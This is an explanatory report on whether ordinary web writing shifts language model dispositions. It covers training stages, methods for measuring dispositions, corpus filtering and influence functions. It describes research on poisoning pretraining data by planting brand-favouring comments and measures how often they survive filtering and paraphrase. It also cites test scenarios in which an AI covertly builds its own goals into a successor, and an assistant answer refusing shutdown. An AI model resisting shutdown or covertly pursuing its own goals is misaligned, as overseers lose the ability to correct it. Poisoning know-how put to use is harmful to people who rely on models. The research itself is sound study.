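# Can ordinary public web writing measurably shift the dispositions of future language models?

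## How language models are trained and what it means to shift a disposition

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a chatbot produces an answer by repeating that step many times. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these by running the program over enormous amounts of writing, much of it from the public web. Most of the people who wrote those pages were writing for other people, with no plan to train a model. The question is whether such writing changes what later models value, believe and tend to do, and by how much.

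### The stages of training

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they include common words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. An English word averages a little over one token. During training, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next at each position in a passage. The loss at that position is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Training software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation includes no measure of whether a sentence is true or admirable, and it is the same for an essay on whether machines deserve trust as for a railway timetable.

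Developers train language models in stages, using different material in each. Few publish that material. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The figures below are for the "Think" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Stage | Material | 7B model | 32B model |
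|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Crawled web text, academic PDFs, code | 5.9 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected maths, code, question answering, some instructions and worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, merged |
| Long-context extension | Long scientific documents mixed with midtraining text | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
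| Supervised finetuning | Prompts with model answers | 45.4 billion tokens | 45.2 billion tokens |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 150,000 pairs | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers earn a score | About 105,000 prompts | About 105,000 prompts |

The stages in the first three rows produce the base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. The last three stages are called post-training. Supervised finetuning uses the same loss as before, applied to the answers in example conversations. Preference tuning raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

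The share of training tokens used in each stage varies between developers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts long-context training as part of midtraining, which brings the midtraining total for the smaller Olmo model to 150 billion tokens. By the same count, SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, had 3.2 trillion tokens of midtraining after 8 trillion of pretraining. Token counts are also a poor guide to how much a stage influences the model. Supervised finetuning of the 7B model in the table used less than a hundredth as many tokens as pretraining, yet it is a main step in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

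### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency in what a model says or chooses across many prompts. Examples include a preference for one car maker, an opinion on immigration, trust in people and a willingness to deceive. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use the term in much the same way, to mean the "underlying tendencies" behind responses in social situations.

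For values there is a more exact version. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put 50 questions on each of 11 topics to a model and sampled five answers to each question. A second model then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Averaged over all questions x and answers y on a topic T, this gives

v(T) = average over x and y of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)].

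A value in this sense is three numbers attached to a topic, and no single answer can establish it or refute it.

The same researchers distinguish values from facts. Answering "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" requires a judgement, while a question about the current immigration rate can be answered with a number. A model that has learned the new number has learned a fact. Beliefs fall between values and facts. If a model has learned the claim that Pfizer's vaccine has fewer side effects than Moderna's, it may only have memorised a sentence. If it also favours Pfizer on distribution and on protection against new variants, which the sentence didn't mention, it is better described as having a preference.

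A model's style can change, for example by becoming chattier or using more lists, without changing what the model recommends. Psychologists also use the term "response style" for a habit of agreeing or choosing extreme answers whatever the question, which is easy to mistake for an opinion. *Machine individuality* (2026) tried to separate response style from opinion in models' ratings. The part that was both stable and specific to how a model rated particular items averaged 16.9%, ranging from 4.8% to 34.0% across sets of ratings. This part is measurable, but it is a modest share of what makes models look different.

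A base model will continue a text in whatever voice the text sets up. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, therefore define an "alignment prior" as the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when a prompt casts it as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. Post-trained models keep some of this flexibility. *EigenBench* (2025), which scores models on values by having them judge one another's answers, combined five models with five instructions about what character to adopt. The instruction explained 79% of the variation in scores. The underlying model explained 21%, and a disposition is this smaller tendency that persists across instructions.

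### How researchers measure dispositions

The simplest test is a forced choice between two actions. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of a language model, each offering one action that developers would want and one that they would not. In one, an AI system designing its successor can either build in its developers' goals or covertly build in its own. A model's misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which it picks the unwanted action. The test is easy to run and works on small base models. But picking an option on paper is very different from carrying it out, and the researchers call their single-turn scenarios simplistic.

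The format of a question also affects a model's answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave models a popular political questionnaire and got substantively different answers when they stopped forcing the models to choose an option. Answers varied with how they forced the choice, how they worded the questions, and whether the models could write open-ended responses. It isn't clear whether closed options overstate or understate a model's leanings. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one team that found models' choices became more random after it corrected for the order and labels of the options, and another that found cultural leanings grew stronger without the closed options.

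A second method compares the probabilities a model gives to different completions, instead of reading its answers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) seeded pretraining data with text favouring one brand over a rival. For each pair of brands, they used 20 held-out prompts to check whether the model gave a higher probability to a completion praising the favoured brand than to the same completion with the names swapped. This method suits base models because it doesn't require them to follow instructions, and it can detect small changes.

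Comparing the probabilities a model gives to two options can also detect changes that no user would see. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a grammar test on Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, in which the correct verb was more likely than the incorrect one 75% of the time but was never the model's most likely next token. It also isn't safe to assume a baseline of 50%. In the brand experiment, models that had seen none of the planted text still favoured the chosen brand 51% to 57% of the time.

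Questionnaires written for people have a worse problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as

answer = m + k(trait − m) + bias + noise,

where m is the midpoint of the scale and k is +1 for an item like "I worry about things" and −1 for an item like "I keep my cool". A real trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions. A habit of choosing high numbers pushes them the same way. Among 20,993 people, average answers to the two kinds of neuroticism item had a correlation of −0.82. Among 56 language models it was +0.68, and five of the models gave one identical number to every item in the inventory. Across five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% between people. More capable models showed less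 of it, but it did not disappear.

Opinion survey results also depend on how researchers generate and score a model's answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models with human answers to the World Values Survey, using the mean squared difference between average answers. One Mistral model was 0.022 from the United States when it reasoned before answering and the experiment sampled its answers, but 0.188 away when the experiment took only the most likely continuation. That change is larger than the distance between Germany and Iran, which is 0.069. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) warns that the ranking of which groups of Americans a model matches best may change when researchers use its full distribution of answers instead of its top answer.

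Simulated tasks come closest to ordinary use. Taubenfeld and colleagues turned questionnaire items into 2,262 everyday dilemmas and asked 25 models for free-form advice. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. All ten human annotators said to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking the trip. All 25 models' self-ratings fell in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. But in dilemmas where people disagreed about what to do, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

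Another model usually classifies the free-form answers. In this case the researchers checked 100 of its classifications by hand and agreed with all of them; Bhatia and colleagues reached 92% agreement in a similar check. The dilemmas also required models to commit to one action, which hides how often they would have hedged. Models small enough for academic groups to pretrain several times can't handle more demanding simulations with tools and many steps. The experiments with the best control over the training text therefore tend to have the crudest tests of behaviour.

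### What "measurably" requires

To show that a body of text shifted a model, researchers need a comparison model whose training differed only in that text. Comparing two commercial chatbots doesn't work because they differ in nearly everything else too. Tice and colleagues came close with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, alike in design, that each took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train. The match was imperfect because their filter for text about AI flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they filled the gap by repeating other documents. The model trained on filtered data therefore had fewer distinct pages as well as fewer pages about AI.

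The difference must also be larger than chance would produce. Two training runs with the same recipe produce different models. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice in parallel for their 32B model, and the two results scored 46.5 and 44.1 on one mathematics benchmark. That benchmark tests skill, and dispositions could vary more or less than skill does. Prompt wording adds further variation, so Tice and colleagues averaged over four phrasings and both orders of the answers. They lacked the resources to repeat training runs, so their error bars don't include variation between runs. A thirty-point gap between two models is very unlikely to be an accident of training, but a three-point gap is weak evidence when each model was trained only once.

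Last, the effect has to appear outside the test's format and subject matter. Tice and colleagues held back 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks and generated no training documents for them. Adding stories and articles about misbehaving AI raised the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 51% on the questions those documents covered, but the rate stayed at 40% on the held-back questions. That looks more like learning about particular scenarios than a general change of disposition.

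However, the held-back questions still had two options each, and midtraining for all the models had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice material. Graf and colleagues likewise tested each base model in the same format as the text they had planted. The same shift in free-form answers or simulated tasks would be much stronger evidence than either test alone.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about web writing and AI often treat four questions as one. The easiest to test is whether text can shift a model's dispositions at all, because researchers can write the text themselves and use as much as they like. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens in the models that received them. A positive result in this kind of experiment shows that such a shift is possible.

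It is harder to establish whether ordinary text does the same. Sincere writers contradict one another, wander off the subject and don't produce thousands of variations on one scenario. Experiments on this question remove real writing from the training data, or add more of it, and compare the resulting models.

One person's 1,000-word essay is roughly 1,300 tokens, or about one part in 4.5 billion of the pretraining text of Olmo 3 7B. Influence need not be proportional to token share, but many people's writing could have a large collective effect even if each person's effect is too small for any experiment to detect. The case for writing with future models in mind depends on whether a writer hopes to contribute to a collective effect or to have an individual one.

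A shift from pretraining may not survive the later training that produces the released assistant, which is the version nearly everyone uses. When planted text made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens, Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen brand 19 points more often than a clean model did. After supervised finetuning on data with no planted text, the difference was 2.6 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised finetuning largely sets the stances a model expresses, often early in that stage, though they did not vary the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues trained models on different pretraining text and found that differences between them survived both supervised finetuning and preference tuning. They did not use reinforcement learning, which is now a standard part of leading developers' post-training.

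## How a web page gets into a training corpus

Writing has to reach a training corpus before it can shift a model, and developers throw away most of what web crawlers collect. Three projects have published their selection methods in enough detail to trace a page through each step. DCLM is a public test bed for comparing ways to build training data, FineWeb is a dataset from Hugging Face, and Dolma 3 is the corpus behind Olmo 3. All three take web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web.

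| What remains | DCLM | FineWeb | Dolma 3 (web pages only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawl | 240 trillion tokens | – | 252.6 billion documents |
| After language and rule-based filters | 13% of tokens | 36 trillion tokens | 38.7 billion documents |
| After deduplication | – | 20 trillion tokens | 9.7 billion documents |
| Final dataset | 3.8 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 3.15 billion documents |

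Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) report the FineWeb figures in *The FineWeb Datasets*, and Ettinger and colleagues report those for Dolma 3. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) reran DCLM's filters on a random sample and report the 13% figure in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. DCLM ended up with 1.6% of its original tokens, and Dolma 3 used 1.2% of its original documents.

### Crawling and text extraction

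A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot roughly once a month, and the training corpus Dolma 3 pools 104 of them, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. Some pages never enter the archive because their site tells crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, or limits how many pages one visitor may request. Pew Research Center, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), also expects Common Crawl to underrepresent sites with paywalls or logins.

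Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that a browser would run, so anything that loads afterwards is missing. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in its pages and found no text advertisements, because the slots were still empty. Posts and comments that a site loads by script would be missing for the same reason.

The saved page is still full of menus, cookie notices and footers, so a second program, called an extractor, tries to pull out the main text. The choice of extractor strongly affects which pages reach the corpus. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same pages, including jusText, which looks for blocks of full sentences, and trafilatura, which also tries to keep lists and comments. They then applied the DCLM filters to each result. Of the pages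 that survived at least once, only 39% survived with more than one extractor. For about a quarter of the websites with at least 50 surviving pages, 60% or more of those pages came from a single extractor. A blog could therefore be well represented in one corpus and nearly absent from another because the two were built with different extractors. Models trained on the three versions scored about equally well on standard language tests, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice the difference.

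### Language filters and rules

The next filters count features of each document's text. In Dolma 3, limits on length removed 40% of all documents, more than any other rule. Limits on symbols and non-alphabetic characters removed another 22%, and limits on repeated text 13%. A blocklist of web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, removed only 1%. One of the last rules drops any document with fewer than five sentences.

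The English filter removed only 2.4% because it ran near the end, when little non-English text was left. When Mohri and colleagues applied an English filter by itself to a sample of DCLM's crawl, it kept 28% of the tokens. These three datasets are English by design, so an essay in Polish or Hindi has almost no chance of entering them.

FineWeb's layout rules drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines. Together, these rules removed about 22% of the tokens in a test. Penedo and colleagues chose them from 16 candidates because they raised scores on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. An essay in ordinary paragraphs passes easily, but poems, chat logs and pages of links are more likely to fail, whatever they contain.

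Rules like these can also remove text that developers want. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with 245 billion raw pages from outside companies and from part of Common Crawl. A widely used set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the pipeline's selected web pages on science, code and mathematics. Its developers therefore sorted pages by subject first and wrote separate rules for each. Other developers may do the same for other kinds of writing, so other corpora won't necessarily lose as much text as Dolma 3 did.

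### Deduplication

The same text appears on the web many times, and Common Crawl also captures the same page again and again. Dolma 3 first removed exact copies, which cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. It then looked for near-copies by breaking each document into short overlapping sequences of tokens. The similarity of two documents A and B is

J(A, B) = (sequences found in both) ÷ (distinct sequences found in either).

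Dolma 3's near-duplicate filter was designed to catch pairs of documents with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, and it kept only the most recently crawled version. A last pass removed long passages repeated across documents, leaving at least one copy of each.

Deduplication leaves only one copy of an essay that might shift a model, even if a thousand sites repost it. But it can keep all the essays of a thousand people who argue for the same view in their own words, because those essays share few sequences.

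FineWeb removes duplicates within each of its 96 snapshots but not across them. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the resulting models. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was worse than the nine-tenths they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. An essay online since 2013 could in principle appear 96 times in FineWeb, compared with once in Dolma 3's deduplicated pool.

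Repeated captures also make the overall losses look higher than the losses for any one page. Dolma 3's 252.6 billion documents count every capture of a page separately. Of the 9.7 billion distinct documents that passed the rules and deduplication, about a third ended up in training.

### Quality scores and the weighting of sources

Dolma 3 then gives every document a quality score with fastText, a fast classifier that works from the words and short phrases in a text. Ettinger and colleagues trained it with instructions and answers, chatbot conversations, and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms as the good examples. The poor examples were ordinary web pages that had already passed DCLM's rules. The score therefore measures how much a document resembles a helpful explanation. DCLM uses a similar score and keeps roughly the top tenth of pages.

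Pages must pass a stricter test to enter FineWeb's educational subset. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a smaller model to imitate those ratings, and kept pages scoring at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The subset has a larger share of pages on education, history, culture and politics than the full dataset, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

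None of these tests checks whether a text is true. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that its model-based filter rejected pages mainly for garbled or fragmented text, rather than for factual errors or poor opinions. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed Dolma 3's filters when Graf and colleagues tested it. Filters that don't assess opinions can still change the balance of views in a corpus if people with different views tend to write in different styles or on different sites.

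Pages that pass the filters don't all count equally. Dolma 3 sorts web pages into the 24 topics of *Organize the Web* (2025), a system for labelling pages by subject and format, and then into 20 quality bands. To choose the share of each topic, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures and tested each on mathematics, code and question answering. They fitted an equation that predicts the scores from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted scores. The resulting mixture greatly increased the share of pages about science and software.

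Within a topic, better-scoring documents appear more often. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% are discarded and the top 5% appear seven times. Two essays on the same subject can therefore enter the corpus with very different weights, regardless of how many people read them.

Web pages make up 76% of the tokens in the final mix, academic PDFs 14%, and code 7%. Most of the rest is mathematical text. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

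Future filters may be looser. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of documents to keep rose from the top 3% towards the top 10–30% as computing power grew. Mohri and colleagues found that large models trained for long enough did better on unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. But they trained on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, and they estimate that using DCLM's whole crawl unfiltered might become the best choice only at around 10^30 operations, ten million times the first paper's estimate for when keeping the top 10–30% is best.

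### How often reader comments get through

The best estimate of how often a specific kind of everyday writing gets into a training corpus is for comments under web pages. Graf and colleagues studied comments because a propagandist might use them, but the measurements also apply to sincere comments. They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4%. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the existing comments with texts averaging 37.5 words and ran the copies through Dolma 3's tools.

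The text extractor kept 71.9% of the placed comments. Of the pages that carried them, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the English filters, and 47.1% of the remainder scored high enough for quality. Multiplying those three rates gives 5.5%. For a page drawn at random from the crawl, the chance that it has comments and that a placed comment reaches the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

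The first factor reflects that most crawled pages have no comments, so it doesn't apply to a comment that is already on a page. That comment's chance of surviving extraction and filtering is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%, which would raise the chance to about 5%. For a page in English, leaving out the English filters gives about 10%, assuming that English pages pass the other filters at the average rate. If the filters will keep the page anyway, extraction is the main remaining hurdle, and the comment's chance is roughly 72%.

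The filters score whole documents, so whether a comment survives filtering depends mostly on the page around it. Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

They compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3's pool. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of kept documents. Most crawled pages are filtered out, so pages with surviving comments would make up more than 0.13% of what is kept, and nearer 2% if other pages pass the filters about as often as comment pages do. This assumes that somebody has placed a text on every page with comments, which no real group of writers does. A 37-word comment is also a tiny part of a document, while an entire Wikipedia article is about its subject.

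The estimate is also limited because it uses one set of filters and one public crawl, and the researchers placed no comments on live sites. Some sites that appear to accept comments may block automated ones, which matters for propaganda but much less for a person writing their own comments.

### Essays, threads and social posts

A public essay in English is very well suited to the filters because it has full sentences, enough length and little repetition. If it explains something, it also resembles the examples of good text. It is most at risk of being left out if its site blocks crawlers, the extractor misses the main text, or the developers have reduced its topic's share of the corpus.

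Forum threads have more mixed prospects. Short replies, signatures and quoted posts can break the rules on line length and repetition, but explanatory Reddit posts are among the examples that define quality for Dolma 3. The type of filter also matters. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on the full FineWeb dataset were better at predicting text from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan than models trained on its educational subset, which were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers.

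Social media posts are the most poorly represented in a public crawl, because many are behind a login or loaded by scripts, and a single post rarely has five sentences. Paywalled journalism is probably scarce too, even though it is long and polished. The remaining text overrepresents people who publish openly and write explanatory prose in paragraphs, who are a small and unusual share of those who express opinions online.

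### Text that models rewrite before training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this for *Nemotron-CC*, a dataset from NVIDIA, because filters like those of DCLM and FineWeb's educational subset remove 90% of the data. Rephrasing produces more training text from the same pages.

Graf and colleagues tested what happens to a claim in this process by placing texts favouring one brand over another in 300 documents that had passed every filter. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased each document, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. The claim remained in 65.3% of the rewritten documents, but the question-and-answer format survived in only 34.3%. Strings of random characters, tested separately, almost always disappeared.

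Paraphrasing keeps most plain claims but changes much of the form around them. That could matter for dispositions, since the replaced wording may be what conveys a writer's hesitation, warmth or contempt. Nobody has measured this for essays. A longer piece that repeats its argument may keep its main claim more often than a short comment on an unrelated page.

Rewriting can also change a text much more than a paraphrase does. For the midtraining of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues selected Reddit forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o-mini turn posts and replies into multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9% of the midtraining tokens. A fact in a reply can easily become the answer to a question, but the format leaves little room for the writer's attitude to that fact. About 58% of the midtraining tokens came from sources that the developers label synthetic.

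### AI writing on the open web

The pages are also changing. In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through a program that detects AI writing. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of it. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%. The second figure is less certain because the researchers could read a date on only 10–15% of pages.

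The program also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably by mistake. Its threshold was low, at 0.2 on a scale from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI-written, so some of the 10% must be human writing that a chatbot edited.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that people still wrote about 90% of the pages in the snapshot, and about 65% of the dated recent ones, without obvious AI help. If AI pages add to human pages rather than replace them, the human share of recent writing has fallen by about a third. That is a small loss compared with filtering, which discards most of the crawl. The loss may be smaller still in corpora that draw on many years of snapshots, such as Dolma 3. Its last snapshot is from December 2024, around when the program flagged about 5% of .com pages.

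Pew measured pages before any filtering, and quality filters could raise or lower the share of AI writing. AI writing is about nine times as common on .com sites as on .edu sites, so a filter that favours academic sites would remove some of it. But Dolma 3's classifier was trained partly on conversations with chatbots as examples of good text, so it may score fluent AI explanations highly.

### The corpora of leading developers

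All of these figures describe open projects. The companies behind the most widely used models say little about their training text, and Penedo and colleagues describe selection methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, which may reach pages that Common Crawl misses or skip pages that it saves. Developers can also buy text that no public crawl contains, possibly including paywalled writing.

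Outsiders don't know how strictly these companies filter pages, whether they strip out comments, how often they repeat favoured pages or how much text they have models rewrite. Any of these choices could change a page's chances several-fold. Anyone can look for an essay in Dolma 3, but the essay's author usually can't find out whether it was in a leading commercial model's training data, let alone how many times.

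## Tracing a model's behaviour back to single documents

Finding an essay in a training corpus shows that a model could have learned from it, but not how much the essay changed the model. Researchers try to estimate this effect with data attribution methods. They choose a query, which is a prompt and the answer they want to explain, and score each training document by its estimated contribution to that answer. Many of these methods are versions of the influence function, a 1970s statistical tool for calculating how much one observation affects an estimate.

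### The leave-one-out question

The most direct test is to remove one document, train the model again and check whether the answer has become less likely. Suppose there are n training documents, and training ends at the parameters θ* that give the lowest average loss. Write θ₋z for the parameters after training without document z. The leave-one-out effect of z on a query q is

effect(z, q) = L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ*),

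where L is the loss. A positive effect means that the answer became less likely without z, so z supported it. Testing every document this way takes n training runs, which for the web pages in Dolma 3 would be 3.15 billion.

The influence function replaces the retraining with calculus. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive it by giving z an adjustable extra weight ε:

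θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to 0 gives the ordinary model, and setting it to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing z. At a minimum the slope of the total loss is zero, so

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the change in the loss for a small rise in that parameter. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

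H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

H is the Hessian, a square table with an entry for every pair of parameters that describes how the average training loss curves around θ*. Multiplying by the query's gradient converts the change in parameters into a change in the query's loss, and multiplying by −1/n turns extra weight into removal:

effect(z, q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

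The document's gradient, on the right, shows which parameters z would change if the model trained on nothing else. The inverse Hessian corrects for all the other text. Parameters can move a long way in directions where the average loss stays nearly flat, but only slightly where it rises steeply, because moving further would worsen the model's predictions on other text. The query's gradient measures how much the answer depends on that movement. Researchers usually drop the 1/n because it is the same for every document and doesn't affect the ranking.

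The formula is easy to check when the model is an average. If ten numbers have a mean of 50 and one of them is 90, removing the 90 lowers the mean to 45.6. When the loss is half the squared distance from each number, H equals 1 and the formula predicts a fall of (90 − 50)/10 = 4, to 46. The formula's error shrinks as n grows.

Language models don't meet the assumptions behind the derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, many parameter settings fit the data equally well, and H may have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore used a modified Hessian that is always invertible. The modified formula estimates how the finished model would change if researchers adjusted it to fit z slightly better while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to their current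 values. This is a narrower question than leave-one-out. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training, and a text could affect a disposition through such a reorganisation.

### Approximating the Hessian

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which is too large to store or invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that avoid using the full Hessian, and also tried a refinement of the third.

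| Method | What it uses in place of the Hessian | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (GradSim) | Nothing: it compares the two gradients directly | None |
| TrackStar | A table of how compressed gradients vary together, across training documents and queries | One pass over the training data |
| K-FAC | A separate approximation for each layer, built from two small tables | One pass |
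| EK-FAC | K-FAC with re-estimated amounts of curvature | Two passes |

GradSim needs the least computation, but it treats all directions as equally easy to move in. TrackStar also reduces the weight of directions that are common to most of the queries, which would otherwise dominate the scores. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) assumes that layers don't interact, and that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the error signals that training sends back through it. Two small tables can then describe the layer, one for its inputs and one for its error signals. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block of the Hessian has 281 trillion entries, while the two tables have 34 million in total.

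Computing the gradients of the training documents then takes the most computation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimate that ranking a whole pretraining corpus for one query takes about as much computation as pretraining itself. They instead scored a sample of 5 million passages (2.5 billion tokens) and handled many queries in the same pass. Other researchers compress each gradient to a short list of numbers that they can store and reuse. Sampling can show what kinds of text matter, but it is little help to an individual author, because a 2.5-billion-token sample of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining text would contain only about one passage in 2,400.

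### What influential documents look like

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. In one of their queries, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing". They had little or no connection with its meaning, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution.

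For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was science fiction in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Other leading passages described a man close to death in a desert and a day with chronic illness. The three passages have few words in common with the query but share its theme of wanting to go on living, and two of them don't involve a machine. When models played a character, Grosse and colleagues traced the behaviour mainly to examples or descriptions of similar behaviour, which they take as a sign that the models were imitating rather than planning.

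This is suggestive evidence that ordinary writing contributes to how a model presents itself, but it has gaps. The assistant that gave the answer had gone through post-training, while the influence scores came from the pretrained model. The search covered only part of the corpus, and nobody retrained the model without the Hal passage.

The influence was also spread over many passages. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. The researchers scanned millions of passages, so 1% is tens of thousands. They interpret an influence score of 1 to mean that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 (a rise of about 10%) were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a passage above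 1. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples.

In the printed examples, scores were lower for the larger model. For a question about trading helpfulness against harmlessness, a leading passage for the smaller model scored 0.68 because it contained the phrase "race to the bottom". The top passage for the larger model, about designing an AI agent's objectives, scored 0.13. If this holds generally, larger models are influenced more by what a text means and less by any single text.

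Ruis and colleagues looked for a difference between how models recall facts and how they solve problems. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones each. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 7.4% of its mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Its factual figure was lower partly because its factual questions were more obscure.

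The influential passages for mathematics usually showed how to do the calculation. Passages with code or formulas for the slope of a line appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A passage that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while different factual questions mostly had different influential passages. Posts from StackExchange, a network of sites where volunteers answer questions, were about ten times as common near the top of the mathematical rankings as in the data overall. They were also overrepresented at the bottom, among the passages that made the answers less likely.

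A disposition may be more like a procedure than a fact, because it is a way of responding that carries over from one topic to another. If so, it would come from many texts that show it, few of which would need to state it. But this is an analogy, since Ruis and colleagues tested only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. Their random sample could also have missed rare passages with a large influence.

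### A test with a known answer

In both studies, people judged the rankings by whether the top passages looked relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues instead set up cases where they knew which text was responsible. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, and removed every sentence they could find that displayed it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the removed sentences were the likely source of the first model's correct answers.

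Each test item pairs a correct sentence with a wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers scored each training sentence z by

Δ(z) = influence of z on the correct sentence − influence of z on the wrong one,

which cancels most of what the two sentences have in common. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property | Best method | Simple keyword search |
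|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
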